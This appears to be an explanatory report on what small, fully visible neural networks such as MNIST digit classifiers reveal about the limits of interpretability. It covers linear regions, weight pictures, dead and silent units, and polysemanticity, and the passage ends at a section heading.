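# What small, fully visible neural networks show about the limits of interpretability

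## What is a fully visible network, and what would count as understanding it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. A programmer decides how the units connect, and a computer then sets the numbers inside them by trial and correction on examples. The largest networks, such as those behind chatbots, have many billions of these numbers, and nobody can say in detail how they turn a question into an answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability, one part of this field, as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

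Some neural networks are so small that all their numbers fit on one page, yet people often still cannot explain them, so size is not the only obstacle to understanding a network. Such a network is fully visible, meaning that a researcher has every number and the plan of the connections, and can run the network on any input. This report uses the term "full access" for the researcher's position.

### The classic digit classifier

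MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Many beginners first meet neural networks through a program that sorts these pictures into the digits 0 to 9. The version in *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, has 784 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. It then has two "hidden" layers of 16 units each and an output layer of 10 units, one for each digit. The middle layers are called hidden because they lie between input and output, but anyone with full access to the network can inspect them.

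Every unit receives the values of all the units in the layer before it. It multiplies each value by a number called a weight, adds up the results, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The outcome is the unit's activation. In the notation of Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, slightly simplified:

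h = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming values, w the list of weights, b the bias and σ the nonlinear function. The 3Blue1Brown network uses an older function, the sigmoid, which maps any total into the range from 0 to 1. Most networks now use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. From here on, we assume both hidden layers use ReLU. The ten output units usually don't apply it, and the digit with the highest total is the network's classification.

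One activation is easy to work out by hand. Suppose an image is black except at four pixels, so that the other 780 contribute nothing. Two of the four lie on a pen stroke, with brightness 1.0 and 0.8, and the unit's weights for them are 0.6 and 0.5. The other two lie just above and below the stroke, with brightness 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of −0.4 and −1.0. The bias is −0.3. The total is

(0.6 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 0.8) − (0.4 × 0.5) − (1.0 × 0.2) − 0.3 = 0.3

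and since it is positive, the activation is 0.3 as well. If the last pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.9, the total falls to −0.4 and the activation to zero. With these invented weights the unit is a crude detector of thin horizontal strokes: it is on for a narrow line and off for a blob. 3Blue1Brown offers this as a hope for the whole network, with edges in the first hidden layer and loops and lines in the second. Nothing in the design guarantees it, and only a look at trained weights can settle the matter.

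The full count of parameters, meaning weights and biases together, runs as follows.

| Connections | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

That makes 13,002 parameters, and no person chooses any of them. They start at random values. The computer runs the network on a batch of images with known labels and measures the error with a loss function, such as the squared difference between the actual and the correct outputs. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the computer nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it. Thousands of repetitions produce a working classifier, though as Huchette and colleagues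 point out, there is generally no guarantee that this procedure reaches the best possible setting. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and another 10,000 for testing whether the network does well on digits it wasn't trained on.

### A patchwork of linear regions

A ReLU unit is either off, with an activation of zero, or on, in which case its total passes through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, and so it acts as a single linear function. Huchette and colleagues define a linear region as the set of inputs that turn on the same units. A small case shows how the regions fit together. Take one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

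h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Below x = 1, both units are off and y is zero. Between 1 and 3, only h₁ is on, and y = x − 1. Above 3, both are on, and y = (x − 1) − 2(x − 3) = 5 − x. The graph has three straight pieces that meet where a unit switches on. It is flat until x = 1, rises to 2 at x = 3, and then falls. The fourth combination, with only h₂ on, is impossible because x would have to be both above 3 and no higher than 1.

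With two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a line across the plane. Huchette and colleagues give an example in which three units' lines cut the plane into seven regions, one fewer than the eight possible on/off combinations. In general, one layer of n units with d inputs gives at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. When d is at least n, this sum equals 2ⁿ. The first hidden layer of the digit classifier, with 16 units and 784 inputs, can therefore cut the space of images into as many as 65,536 regions. The second layer can divide those further, giving at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, regions for all 32 hidden units.

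Depth makes it easy to get many linear pieces, or regions, from few units. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with four units per layer, where each layer folds the line from 0 to 1 into a zigzag of four pieces. Three such layers, with twelve units in all, give 64 pieces. Typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum possible number. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) recounts Hanin and Rolnick's result that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units.

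The digit classifier's output for any single image therefore has an exact and complete account. Inside that image's region, each of the ten scores is a weighted sum of 784 pixels plus a constant, so 7,850 numbers specify all ten sums. The same numbers hold for every other image in the region. If enough pixels change, a unit switches and a different set of 7,850 applies. Without the ReLU, one set would hold for all images, but, as Huchette and colleagues note, the layers would then collapse into a single linear function and the network could represent far less.

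### Four things a person might be able to do

3Blue1Brown describes the digit network as "simple enough that you can understand exactly what it's doing". Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, take nearly the opposite view: even the networks that solve MNIST, which they call somewhat trivial, resist compression into a form that people find readable. The two claims do not really conflict, because "understand" means something different in each. The research field has not settled the meaning either. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), it still lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". It helps to separate four abilities that a person may have with respect to a network:

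1. Run it, by carrying out the arithmetic for any input.
2. Predict its output without carrying out the arithmetic.
3. Say what its parts do.
4. State a procedure that it follows and that is shorter than the list of its weights.

This report judges every small network discussed below by these four abilities. We have all four for the two-unit network above. Its arithmetic takes seconds, its output is easy to predict, each unit has a plain job (h₁ starts the climb, h₂ turns it into a descent), and one sentence describes the whole network. With 32 hidden units and 784 inputs, we can have some of these abilities without the others.

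Anyone with full access to a network can run it. Running the digit classifier takes 12,960 multiplications per image. A person who did one every ten seconds would finish in 36 hours, but would know no more about the next image than before. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton set a stricter standard for whole models, which he called simulatability. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a model meets it if one person can realistically take in the whole model at once and work out what it returns for a particular input. A shallow decision tree meets this standard, but a network that takes 36 hours to work through by hand does not.

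Prediction comes closer to what most researchers want. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. Correct predictions don't always require knowledge of the mechanisms. Anyone who knows digits can look at a neat 3 and predict, nearly always correctly, that the classifier will label it 3, without having seen a single weight. A fair test therefore has to use inputs that the network and a human reader respond to differently: misread digits, random noise, or images built from the weights to fool the network. Sharkey and colleagues list building such images among the ways to check an explanation.

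Researchers describe the parts of a network as features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as a loop near the top of the image. The term has no agreed formal definition, and Sharkey and colleagues call satisfying ones elusive. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) formally treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed mixture of units and not necessarily a single unit. Mixtures also let a network store more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the structure both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on the behaviour that goes with it. A circuit is a set of units in the network, with the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a given computation.

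Researchers usually test such beliefs by ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with another value and seeing what changes. In the two-unit network at x = 4, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 1. Setting h₂ to zero raises y to 3. At x = 2 the same ablation changes nothing, because h₂ is already zero. The result therefore depends on which inputs the researcher tries, and it also depends on the replacement value. Zero is a common but arbitrary choice. If a unit's activation is normally around 5, the later layers may never otherwise receive a zero from it. Some researchers therefore substitute the unit's average activation, or its activation on a different input.

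Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when activations from an altered input replace all those outside it. They say that circuits that are small and pass both tests are rare, and that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Even passing these tests may reveal little about what a circuit does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. When the circuits consisted of large blocks of the model, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on the extraction method. The damage showed that the model needed those blocks, but not what they were for.

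The demand for a shorter procedure is the hardest of the four, and Lillicrap and Kording consider it the most important because they hold that, so far at least, a description must be compact to give meaningful understanding. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody has found anything similar for the board game Go. A smaller network is not necessarily easier to understand, since computer scientists can shrink some image classifiers to about 100,000 parameters without making them any easier to read. The shorter procedure must also be accurate. Lillicrap and Kording argue that heavily compressed versions tend to perform badly in complex domains, and a rule that gets many images wrong is not the procedure the network follows. Whether a short rule exists probably depends on the task, since arithmetic follows neat laws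 but handwriting may not.

Lipton's scheme also includes transparency of the training algorithm, which people undisputedly understand well. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. They conclude that researchers should study how networks learn more than what the trained networks contain. This may be good advice, but the training code for the digit classifier is the same whatever weights it produces, so it cannot explain why one trained network classifies a smudged 4 as a 9 and another does not.

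### Why researchers study toy networks

Researchers study toy networks because explanations are hard to check in larger ones. In a toy network, the right answer is sometimes known in advance. A person can set the weights by hand, or compile a short program into them, and then see whether an interpretability method recovers it. Researchers can also test every part of the network. For example, a computer can ablate all 65,536 possible subsets of units in the digit classifier's first hidden layer, which would be impossible for a layer of thousands of units. A network this small also trains on a home computer, so a researcher can retrain it from many random starting points and check whether an explanation holds for more than one set of weights.

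Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on small models may reward methods that fail in the larger systems where safety is at stake. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, argues that if people are ever to understand a model with billions of parameters completely, understanding one with a few hundred should probably become easy first. ARC makes this argument in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all smaller than the digit classifier. It published the networks because they remain hard to explain by its own demanding standard.

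## What do you see when you draw every weight of a digit classifier?

Each of the 16 units in the digit classifier's first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so its 784 weights can be drawn in the same 28 by 28 grid as the image, with blue for positive weights, red for negative ones and brighter colours for larger magnitudes. These 16 pictures show nearly all of the network's parameters. If the first layer detected edges, as 3Blue1Brown had hoped, each picture would show a short blue stroke with red on either side.

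3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from October 2017, describes a trained network that classified about 96 per cent of new images correctly, or about 98 per cent after some changes to the hidden layers. But its weights, drawn as images, looked "almost random", with some loose, blobby patterns and none of the expected edges. When 3Blue1Brown gave the network an image of random noise, it labelled the image a 5, as confidently as it would a real 5.

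Nobody could have guessed that answer from knowing digits alone. 3Blue1Brown attributes it to narrow training, in which every image held one centred digit of standard size and the loss function rewarded only complete confidence. The network could respond sensibly to noise by keeping all ten outputs near zero, but no training example required this. Noise is also much brighter than a typical digit image. In a sample of 5,000 MNIST images, *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) found a mean pixel value of 33.6 out of 255, or 13 per cent of full brightness, and a median of zero. If every brightness is equally likely for each noise pixel, the mean is 50 per cent. This extra brightness can push the weighted sums in the first layer well outside the range they had in training.

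The pictures are poor evidence that the network learned a mess, though it may have.

### Weights that training never changes

For a weight that connects pixel i to a first-layer unit, backpropagation computes

gradient = δ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's total. If the pixel is black in every training image, xᵢ is always zero, and so is the gradient. The weight keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of the 784 pixels are black in all 70,000 MNIST images. With 16 units, that makes 1,040 weights, or 8 per cent of the network's parameters, that no MNIST image can affect. They appear as speckle near the border, and nothing in the picture distinguishes them from weights that matter. On a real digit they have no effect,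 since the network multiplies them by zero. On the noise image they do.

One remedy is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) note in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* that the weights on inputs that never vary, such as MNIST's corner pixels, shrink to zero only with weight decay.

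Their main experiments use inputs that do vary but don't affect the answer. They trained several networks from the same starting weights on a function that depended on only some of its inputs, and all reached a similar loss. When each update used a small batch of examples, the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs shrank, and a drawing of the weights showed which inputs mattered. When each update used the whole dataset, many of those weights remained. Beneventano and colleagues trace this, in simplified networks, to later layers that stop using a unit before its irrelevant weights have shrunk. A strong pattern in a drawing of the first layer may therefore have no effect on the network's output.

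The pictures also depend on how the network is trained. scikit-learn's example *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* trains a network with 40 hidden units for only eight passes through its training images and reaches 95.3 per cent accuracy on test images. According to its documentation, longer training would give much smoother pictures. In bilinear networks, whose weights make more useful pictures, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that adding noise and weight decay during training removed large border values without reducing accuracy.

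### Different weights, same function

Pixels in the middle of the image do vary, but neighbouring ones tend to vary together, as *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* also found. Suppose two neighbours always have the same brightness. The weight pairs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1.5, −0.5) then give exactly the same total. If the brightnesses differ a little, say 0.8 and 0.7, the totals are still close, at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. Yet when drawn, the third pair puts blue next to red and looks like part of an edge detector. Across hundreds of correlated pixels, a great many weight patterns give nearly the same totals, and the training data only weakly favour a tidy one.

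A human reader also looks for shapes, and shapes depend on which pixels are next to each other. As 3Blue1Brown points out, the training algorithm doesn't use this information. If the 784 pixel positions were shuffled the same way in every image, the network would learn just as well, but the pictures of its weights would be unreadable.

Other changes leave the function exactly as it was. The units of a hidden layer can swap places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. Sixteen units have about 21 trillion possible orders, so unit 7 in one trained network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another.

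With ReLU, the size of a unit's weights is also partly arbitrary. The stroke detector from the previous section had an activation of 0.3, so if its outgoing weight to a unit in the next layer is 2, it contributes 0.6 to that unit's input. Multiplying the detector's incoming weights and bias by 10 raises its activation to 3, and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 lowers it to 0.2, so the contribution is still 0.6.

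| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 0.6, 0.5, −0.4, −1.0 | 6, 5, −4, −10 |
| Bias | −0.3 | −3 |
| Activation on the example image | 0.3 | 3 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Rescaling the unit leaves its contribution the same for every image, because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z) whenever c is positive. But scikit-learn's program draws all units on one colour scale, so the rescaled unit would look ten times as strong. Using a separate scale for each unit would hide the size of its weights.

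This rescaling fails for the sigmoid, which 3Blue1Brown's own network used. Increasing a unit's total tenfold, from 0.3 to 3, raises its activation only from 0.57 to 0.95. The sigmoid has a different symmetry, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it, then adjusting the next layer's biases to compensate, leaves the network's function unchanged but swaps blue and red in that unit's picture.

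None of these exact symmetries would hide an edge detector. Reordering moves the pictures around, rescaling changes their contrast and a sign reversal swaps their colours, but edges would stay visible. The symmetries do rule out comparing two networks weight by weight, or judging a unit's importance from its incoming weights alone. The absence of visible edges is due more to correlated pixels and leftover starting values, unless the network learned to classify digits without edges.

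### Beyond the first layer

A unit in the second hidden layer has only 16 incoming weights from the first. They could be drawn in a 4 by 4 grid, but the arrangement would mean nothing because the inputs are other units, not places in an image. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a network's weights to the instructions in a compiled computer program. Anyone can read them, but understanding them requires working out what each stored value stands for. They add that important interactions often run through several layers, and that large networks have too many connections to inspect. The digit classifier has just 256 weights between its hidden layers, which is few enough to inspect, but the other two difficulties remain.

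Feature visualization, a common way to supply the missing labels, generates an image that strongly activates a given unit. Voss and colleagues liken this to naming the variables in the compiled program. But *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes that the generated images can be hard to interpret too, which shifts the problem from interpreting weights to interpreting features.

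Another method is to multiply the weights of successive layers together, ignoring the nonlinear function, so that a deeper unit gets a picture in terms of pixels. This can go badly wrong. Let p and q be the brightness of two pixels, and take two first-layer units and one second-layer unit:

A = max(0, p − q)

B = max(0, q − p)

C = max(0, A + B)

C measures how much the two pixels differ, whichever is brighter. But the multiplied weights are 1 − 1 = 0 for p and −1 + 1 = 0 for q, so its picture is blank. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1, a much larger image classifier. Some of its units detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Units two layers earlier strongly affect them, even though the multiplied weights are close to zero.

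An exact picture of C does exist within each linear region. Where p is greater than q, the picture has a weight of +1 on p and −1 on q, and where q is greater, the signs reverse. Drawing the second hidden layer of the digit classifier exactly could take a different set of pictures for each on/off pattern of the first layer, and there may be up to 65,536 patterns.

Running the network avoids some of this. 3Blue1Brown suggests drawing a 3, slowly extending it into an 8, and watching which first-layer units change as the network's answer changes from 3 to 8. But the experiment explains only one decision at a time. A unit that matters for that decision may respond to unrelated shapes in other images, and other units may never switch on.

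### Two networks, one wrong answer apart

If weight pictures are partly accidents of training, a different training method should be able to improve them without changing the network's performance. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, using a digit classifier with no hidden layer. Its 784 input pixels connect directly to ten outputs, so ten pictures show all the weights.

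They trained one network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For each digit i, this network computes a score yᵢ = wᵢ · x and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

The other network used what they call harmonic loss. It measures the distance dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖ between the image and the digit's weights, and gives nearer digits a higher probability:

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

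where n is a fixed number that sets how sharply probability falls with distance. In both cases the loss is −log p for the correct digit.

Test accuracy was 92.50 per cent with cross-entropy and 92.49 per cent with harmonic loss, a difference of one image in 10,000. The harmonic weights looked like the ten digits, with borders of almost exactly zero, while the cross-entropy weights did not look like digits and had borders full of irrelevant values.

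The formulas explain much of this. A cross-entropy network approaches a probability of 1 only by driving its scores apart without limit, and a black pixel contributes nothing to any score, whatever its weight. A harmonic network reaches a probability of 1 when the distance is zero, which means the weights equal the image. For a black pixel, the squared distance includes the term (w − 0)² = w², whose gradient is 2w, so when training reduces the distance, it pushes that weight toward zero. In a cross-entropy network, someone could also add the same picture, even a portrait, to all ten sets of weights without changing the probabilities, because every score would change by the same amount. The distance formula removes this freedom.

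The two networks even make the same type of decision. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖wᵢ − x‖² = ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ · x + ‖wᵢ‖²

Since ‖x‖² is the same for all ten digits, the digit whose weights wᵢ are nearest to the image x is the one with the largest value of wᵢ · x − ½‖wᵢ‖². This is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias, which an ordinary one-layer classifier can also compute. The ordinary classifier could therefore have had readable weights too, but nothing in cross-entropy training favors them. The two networks are equally accurate but need not misclassify the same images, so we can't treat them as the same function with different weights.

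The result is also hard to extend to networks with hidden layers. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, agree that cross-entropy gives weight vectors no inherent meaning, and try other measures of distance on MNIST and larger tasks. One of their networks has hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and the new loss replaces only the final layer. That layer's ten templates are lists of 256 activations, which nobody can draw as digits. Miller-Golub and colleagues measure interpretability by how few directions capture most of the variation in the last hidden layer. This measures how compact a representation is, but a compact representation may still be unreadable.

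### Burrell's argument from the pictures

Jenna Burrell drew the hidden units of a small handwriting network in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), a year before 3Blue1Brown's lesson, and reached a broader conclusion. She observed that the network does not divide its task into steps people would recognise, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval. Algorithms can be opaque because companies keep them secret or because most people cannot read code. Burrell argued that machine learning is also opaque because mathematical optimisation over many dimensions does not match the way people reason, and that neither disclosure nor technical training removes this mismatch.

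The pictures alone are not enough to support Burrell's conclusion. Leftover starting values and correlated pixels can make a weight image look meaningless whatever the unit does, and several units could detect a loop together even if none of them looks like one. But the conclusion does not depend on the pictures being hard to read. The harmonic network simply chooses the nearest of ten legible templates, yet it gets about 750 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and a person looking at the templates would probably struggle to say which ones without computing the distances.

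## Why do some units mean several things and others nothing?

In trained networks, some units stay at zero for every image in the dataset, and others respond to things unrelated to each other. Both kinds make it hard to say what the parts of a network do. A picture of a unit's weights doesn't show how often the unit switches on, or for how many different reasons.

### How a ReLU unit dies

When a ReLU unit's total is negative, a small change to its bias or any incoming weight leaves its activation at zero and the loss unchanged, so backpropagation computes a gradient of zero for each of them. The outgoing weights also get a gradient of zero because they multiply an activation of zero, just as the weights on an always-black pixel multiply an input of zero. If the total is negative for every training image, training therefore leaves the unit's bias and all its weights unchanged.

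Some units start training in this state and others enter it later (*The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, 2020). High learning rates and large negative biases make it more likely, according to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024). In *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues tracked the 3,904 units of an image classifier during training. The number of inactive units jumped early on, and few of them recovered. They attribute this to noise from training on small batches, which moves the weights of active units and sometimes makes a unit inactive. Once a unit is inactive, the noise no longer moves its weights. To test this explanation, they trained small networks on 10,000 MNIST images with random noise that moved every unit's weights, including those of inactive units. Far fewer units became inactive than in ordinary training.

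An inactive unit can also recover if earlier layers change the values they feed it. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that units are often inactive at a given training step but rarely throughout training. A first-layer unit in the digit classifier can't recover this way because its inputs are fixed images. Weight decay doesn't revive it either if it shrinks the weights and bias in the same proportion, since the total then keeps its sign.

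### Dead units and silent units

Take a unit that receives two pixels, p and q, each with a brightness between 0 and 1:

total = 0.5p − 0.3q + bias

The total is largest when p is 1 and q is 0. With a bias of −0.6, that maximum is −0.1, so the unit is dead, meaning no image can turn it on. With a bias of −0.4, the maximum is 0.1, and the unit is on whenever p is greater than 0.8 + 0.6q.

The training data may contain no such image. If p and q are neighbours that always have the same brightness, the total is 0.2p − 0.4, which never rises above −0.2. The unit then never switches on for any image in the dataset, and training affects it exactly as it would a dead unit. But on random noise, with p and q independent and every brightness equally likely, it switches on for one image in 30.

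Removing a dead unit never changes a network's output. Removing a silent one changes nothing on the dataset but may change the output on other inputs, such as scans from a new machine or images an attacker has designed to activate the unit. The unit's effect on those inputs is also hard to predict, because training stopped correcting its weights when it fell silent.

Anyone with full access to a network can check whether a first-layer unit is dead by adding its positive weights to its bias. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the sum is zero or less, the unit is dead. This condition is hard to meet with 784 pixels. If half the weights were positive and those averaged 0.03, the bias would have to be about −11.8 or lower. Many first-layer units that researchers call dead are therefore probably only silent. Deeper layers are harder to test because the previous layer can produce only certain combinations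 of activations.

Published counts of units that mean nothing almost always count only inactive units. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a unit dead if it becomes and remains inactive on the training set, and in practice they count activations below 0.01 as inactive. Jeong and Kim (2025), in *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?*, also judge units by their activity on the training samples. They trained a small network to tell noisy sine waves from pure noise. Averaged over 20 runs, the share of inactive units was zero in the first two layers, 15 per cent in the fifth, and 37 per cent in the 64-unit layer before the output.

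Jeong and Kim's second network identified 90 people from single heartbeats, and 75 per cent of the units in one of its layers were silent. It was still right for 85 per cent of the test heartbeats. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales totals during training, reduced the share of silent units to 52.5 per cent. The sine-wave network had no batch normalization, by design, so its share of silent units, 37 per cent, may be higher than usual.

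The share of dead units varies widely among large language models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests that the reason is their activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to keep most units off. At the recommended setting, over 30 per cent of units were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens, or word fragments, which is a much shorter test than a full dataset.

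*Aurora* (2026) used thresholds for near-zero activity to identify dead units in the language model Rnj-1. It found many in the early layers, but under 0.1 per cent of units in the layers beyond the tenth were dead. Of the dead units, 99.7 per cent met the criteria on every dataset tested, including code, mathematics and natural language. Units can thus stay inactive across quite different material, though none of these datasets was designed to activate them. The distinction between units that stayed inactive in testing and units that cannot be activated comes up again with an MNIST network, discussed later, in which 121 of 200 units were judged dead.

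### Two handmade networks for one task

Units with several meanings are a different problem. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to work from 2016. It also describes a well-known example from 2017, a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Nobody knows in advance what such a unit in a large image classifier ought to do. In *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), Bleher therefore set the weights of two tiny networks by hand.

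Both networks have two hidden layers. They take a point (x, y), with each coordinate between −3 and 3, and classify it by quadrant: upper right, upper left, lower left or lower right. Each first-layer unit detects the sign of one coordinate in the first network but combines both coordinates in the second.

| First-layer unit | Four-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | max(0, x) | max(0, x + y) |
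| 2 | max(0, −x) | max(0, y − x) |
| 3 | max(0, −y) | max(0, −x − y) |
| 4 | max(0, y) | none |

In the four-unit network, the second layer has one unit per quadrant. Each unit adds the values for the two signs that fit its quadrant and subtracts 1.25 times the values for the two that don't. For the point (2, 1), the upper-right score is 2 + 1 = 3, the lower-right score is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, and the other two are zero. The network classified all 1,000 test points correctly.

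In the three-unit network, the second layer copies units 1, 2 and 3 as the scores for upper right, upper left and lower left. The lower-right score is max(0, 2 − the sum of all three), so it is high when the first layer's outputs are low. For the input (2, −1.5), unit 1 is 0.5 and the others are zero, which gives a lower-right score of 1.5 and the correct answer. For (2, −0.5), unit 1 is 1.5 and the lower-right score is 0.5, so the network wrongly answers upper right. Its accuracy was 86.6 per cent.

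The fault lies in the choice of mixtures, not in mixing itself. The points (2, −0.5) and (1, 0.5) lie in different quadrants, but both produce first-layer activations of 1.5, 0 and 0, so no later layer can distinguish them. Bleher's trained networks show that other mixtures avoid this problem. With the same numbers of units, training reached 99.7 per cent accuracy for the four-unit design and 99.9 per cent for the three-unit design.

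Training did not reproduce either handmade design. The trained four-unit network had room to give each first-layer unit a single meaning, but two units depended mainly on one coordinate and two mixed both. In the trained three-unit network, two depended mainly on one coordinate and one mixed both. Bleher describes only one trained network of each kind, so other starting weights might give a different split.

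How we label a unit depends on which features we choose. A unit that computes max(0, x + y) is mixed if the features are the signs of x and y. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, x + y becomes a coordinate, so that unit is no longer mixed, but one that computes max(0, x) is. Bleher writes, "Any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours." The quadrant task gives us a good reason to prefer x and y, but few real tasks come with such a clear list of features.

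Automatic measures of polysemanticity have the same difficulty. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that test inputs for different concepts may share a word, so a language-model unit that is active for both river banks and savings banks may just be tracking the word "bank". In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) collected the 50 image patches that most activated each unit of a large image classifier and scored how well they split into distinct groups. Units in later layers scored higher. But one of the three checks compares the real patches with randomly rotated copies of their numerical descriptions. Rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so this check cannot distinguish real groups from chance ones.

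### Too few units, or an unlucky start

The usual explanation for units with several meanings is that the network has too few units. A network that needs ten features and has five units must use some units for more than one feature, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as a problem of dividing limited capacity among features. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), units went from one meaning to several as features became rarer, and both kinds of unit could exist in the same network. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), the share of single-meaning units was highest when there was exactly one unit per feature.

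These last two works have conflicting results on feature rarity. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, networks became more polysemantic as features became more common. The effect of rarity evidently depends on the network and the task. A shortage of units cannot fully explain why units mix features if they also do so when there are enough units for every feature.

Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), showed that one unit can come to represent several features even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. They attribute this to random starting weights, which can by chance give one unit the strongest link to two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both links. Their toy network has n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. Each training input contains a single feature, which the network has to reproduce at the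 output. Only the output units apply ReLU, so a hidden unit can take negative values.

Training also penalises hidden activations, which makes the weights of each feature compete. Up to a constant factor, and before features interfere with each other, the size of a weight w changes at the rate

(1 − L)|w| − λ

where L is the sum of the squares of that feature's weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is greater for larger weights, but the penalty is the same for all. Weights above λ/(1 − L) therefore grow and those below it shrink, until each feature is left with about one unit.

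Two features start out with their strongest link to the same unit with probability 1/m. If both weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false signal in the other's output, and training pushes one of them off the unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature sets the unit to +1 and the other to −1. The output ReLU then removes the negative false signal, so the error is zero and nothing separates the two. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half the collisions have opposite signs, which gives an expected number of polysemantic units of roughly

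n(n − 1) / 4m

With 256 features and 256 units, the formula gives about 64 units with several meanings. With 4,096 units, or 16 for every feature, it still gives about four. Experimental results across this range fitted the formula well.

The set-up favours this outcome because no input contains two features, so sharing a unit causes no errors. If both features appeared together, +1 and −1 would cancel and the network would miss both, so training would tend to separate them. A hidden ReLU unit also could not use opposite signs in this way. The experiment shows that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary networks.

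Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, propose protection against noise as another cause of units with several meanings. Dropout, a common training technique, adds noise by setting a random fraction of units to zero at each step. If that fraction is 20 per cent in each of five layers, then by their formulas a code without redundancy keeps 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of its capacity, while an error-correcting code keeps 80 per cent. The error-correcting code spreads each piece of information over several units, so each unit carries parts of several pieces.

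### Mixed units without superposition

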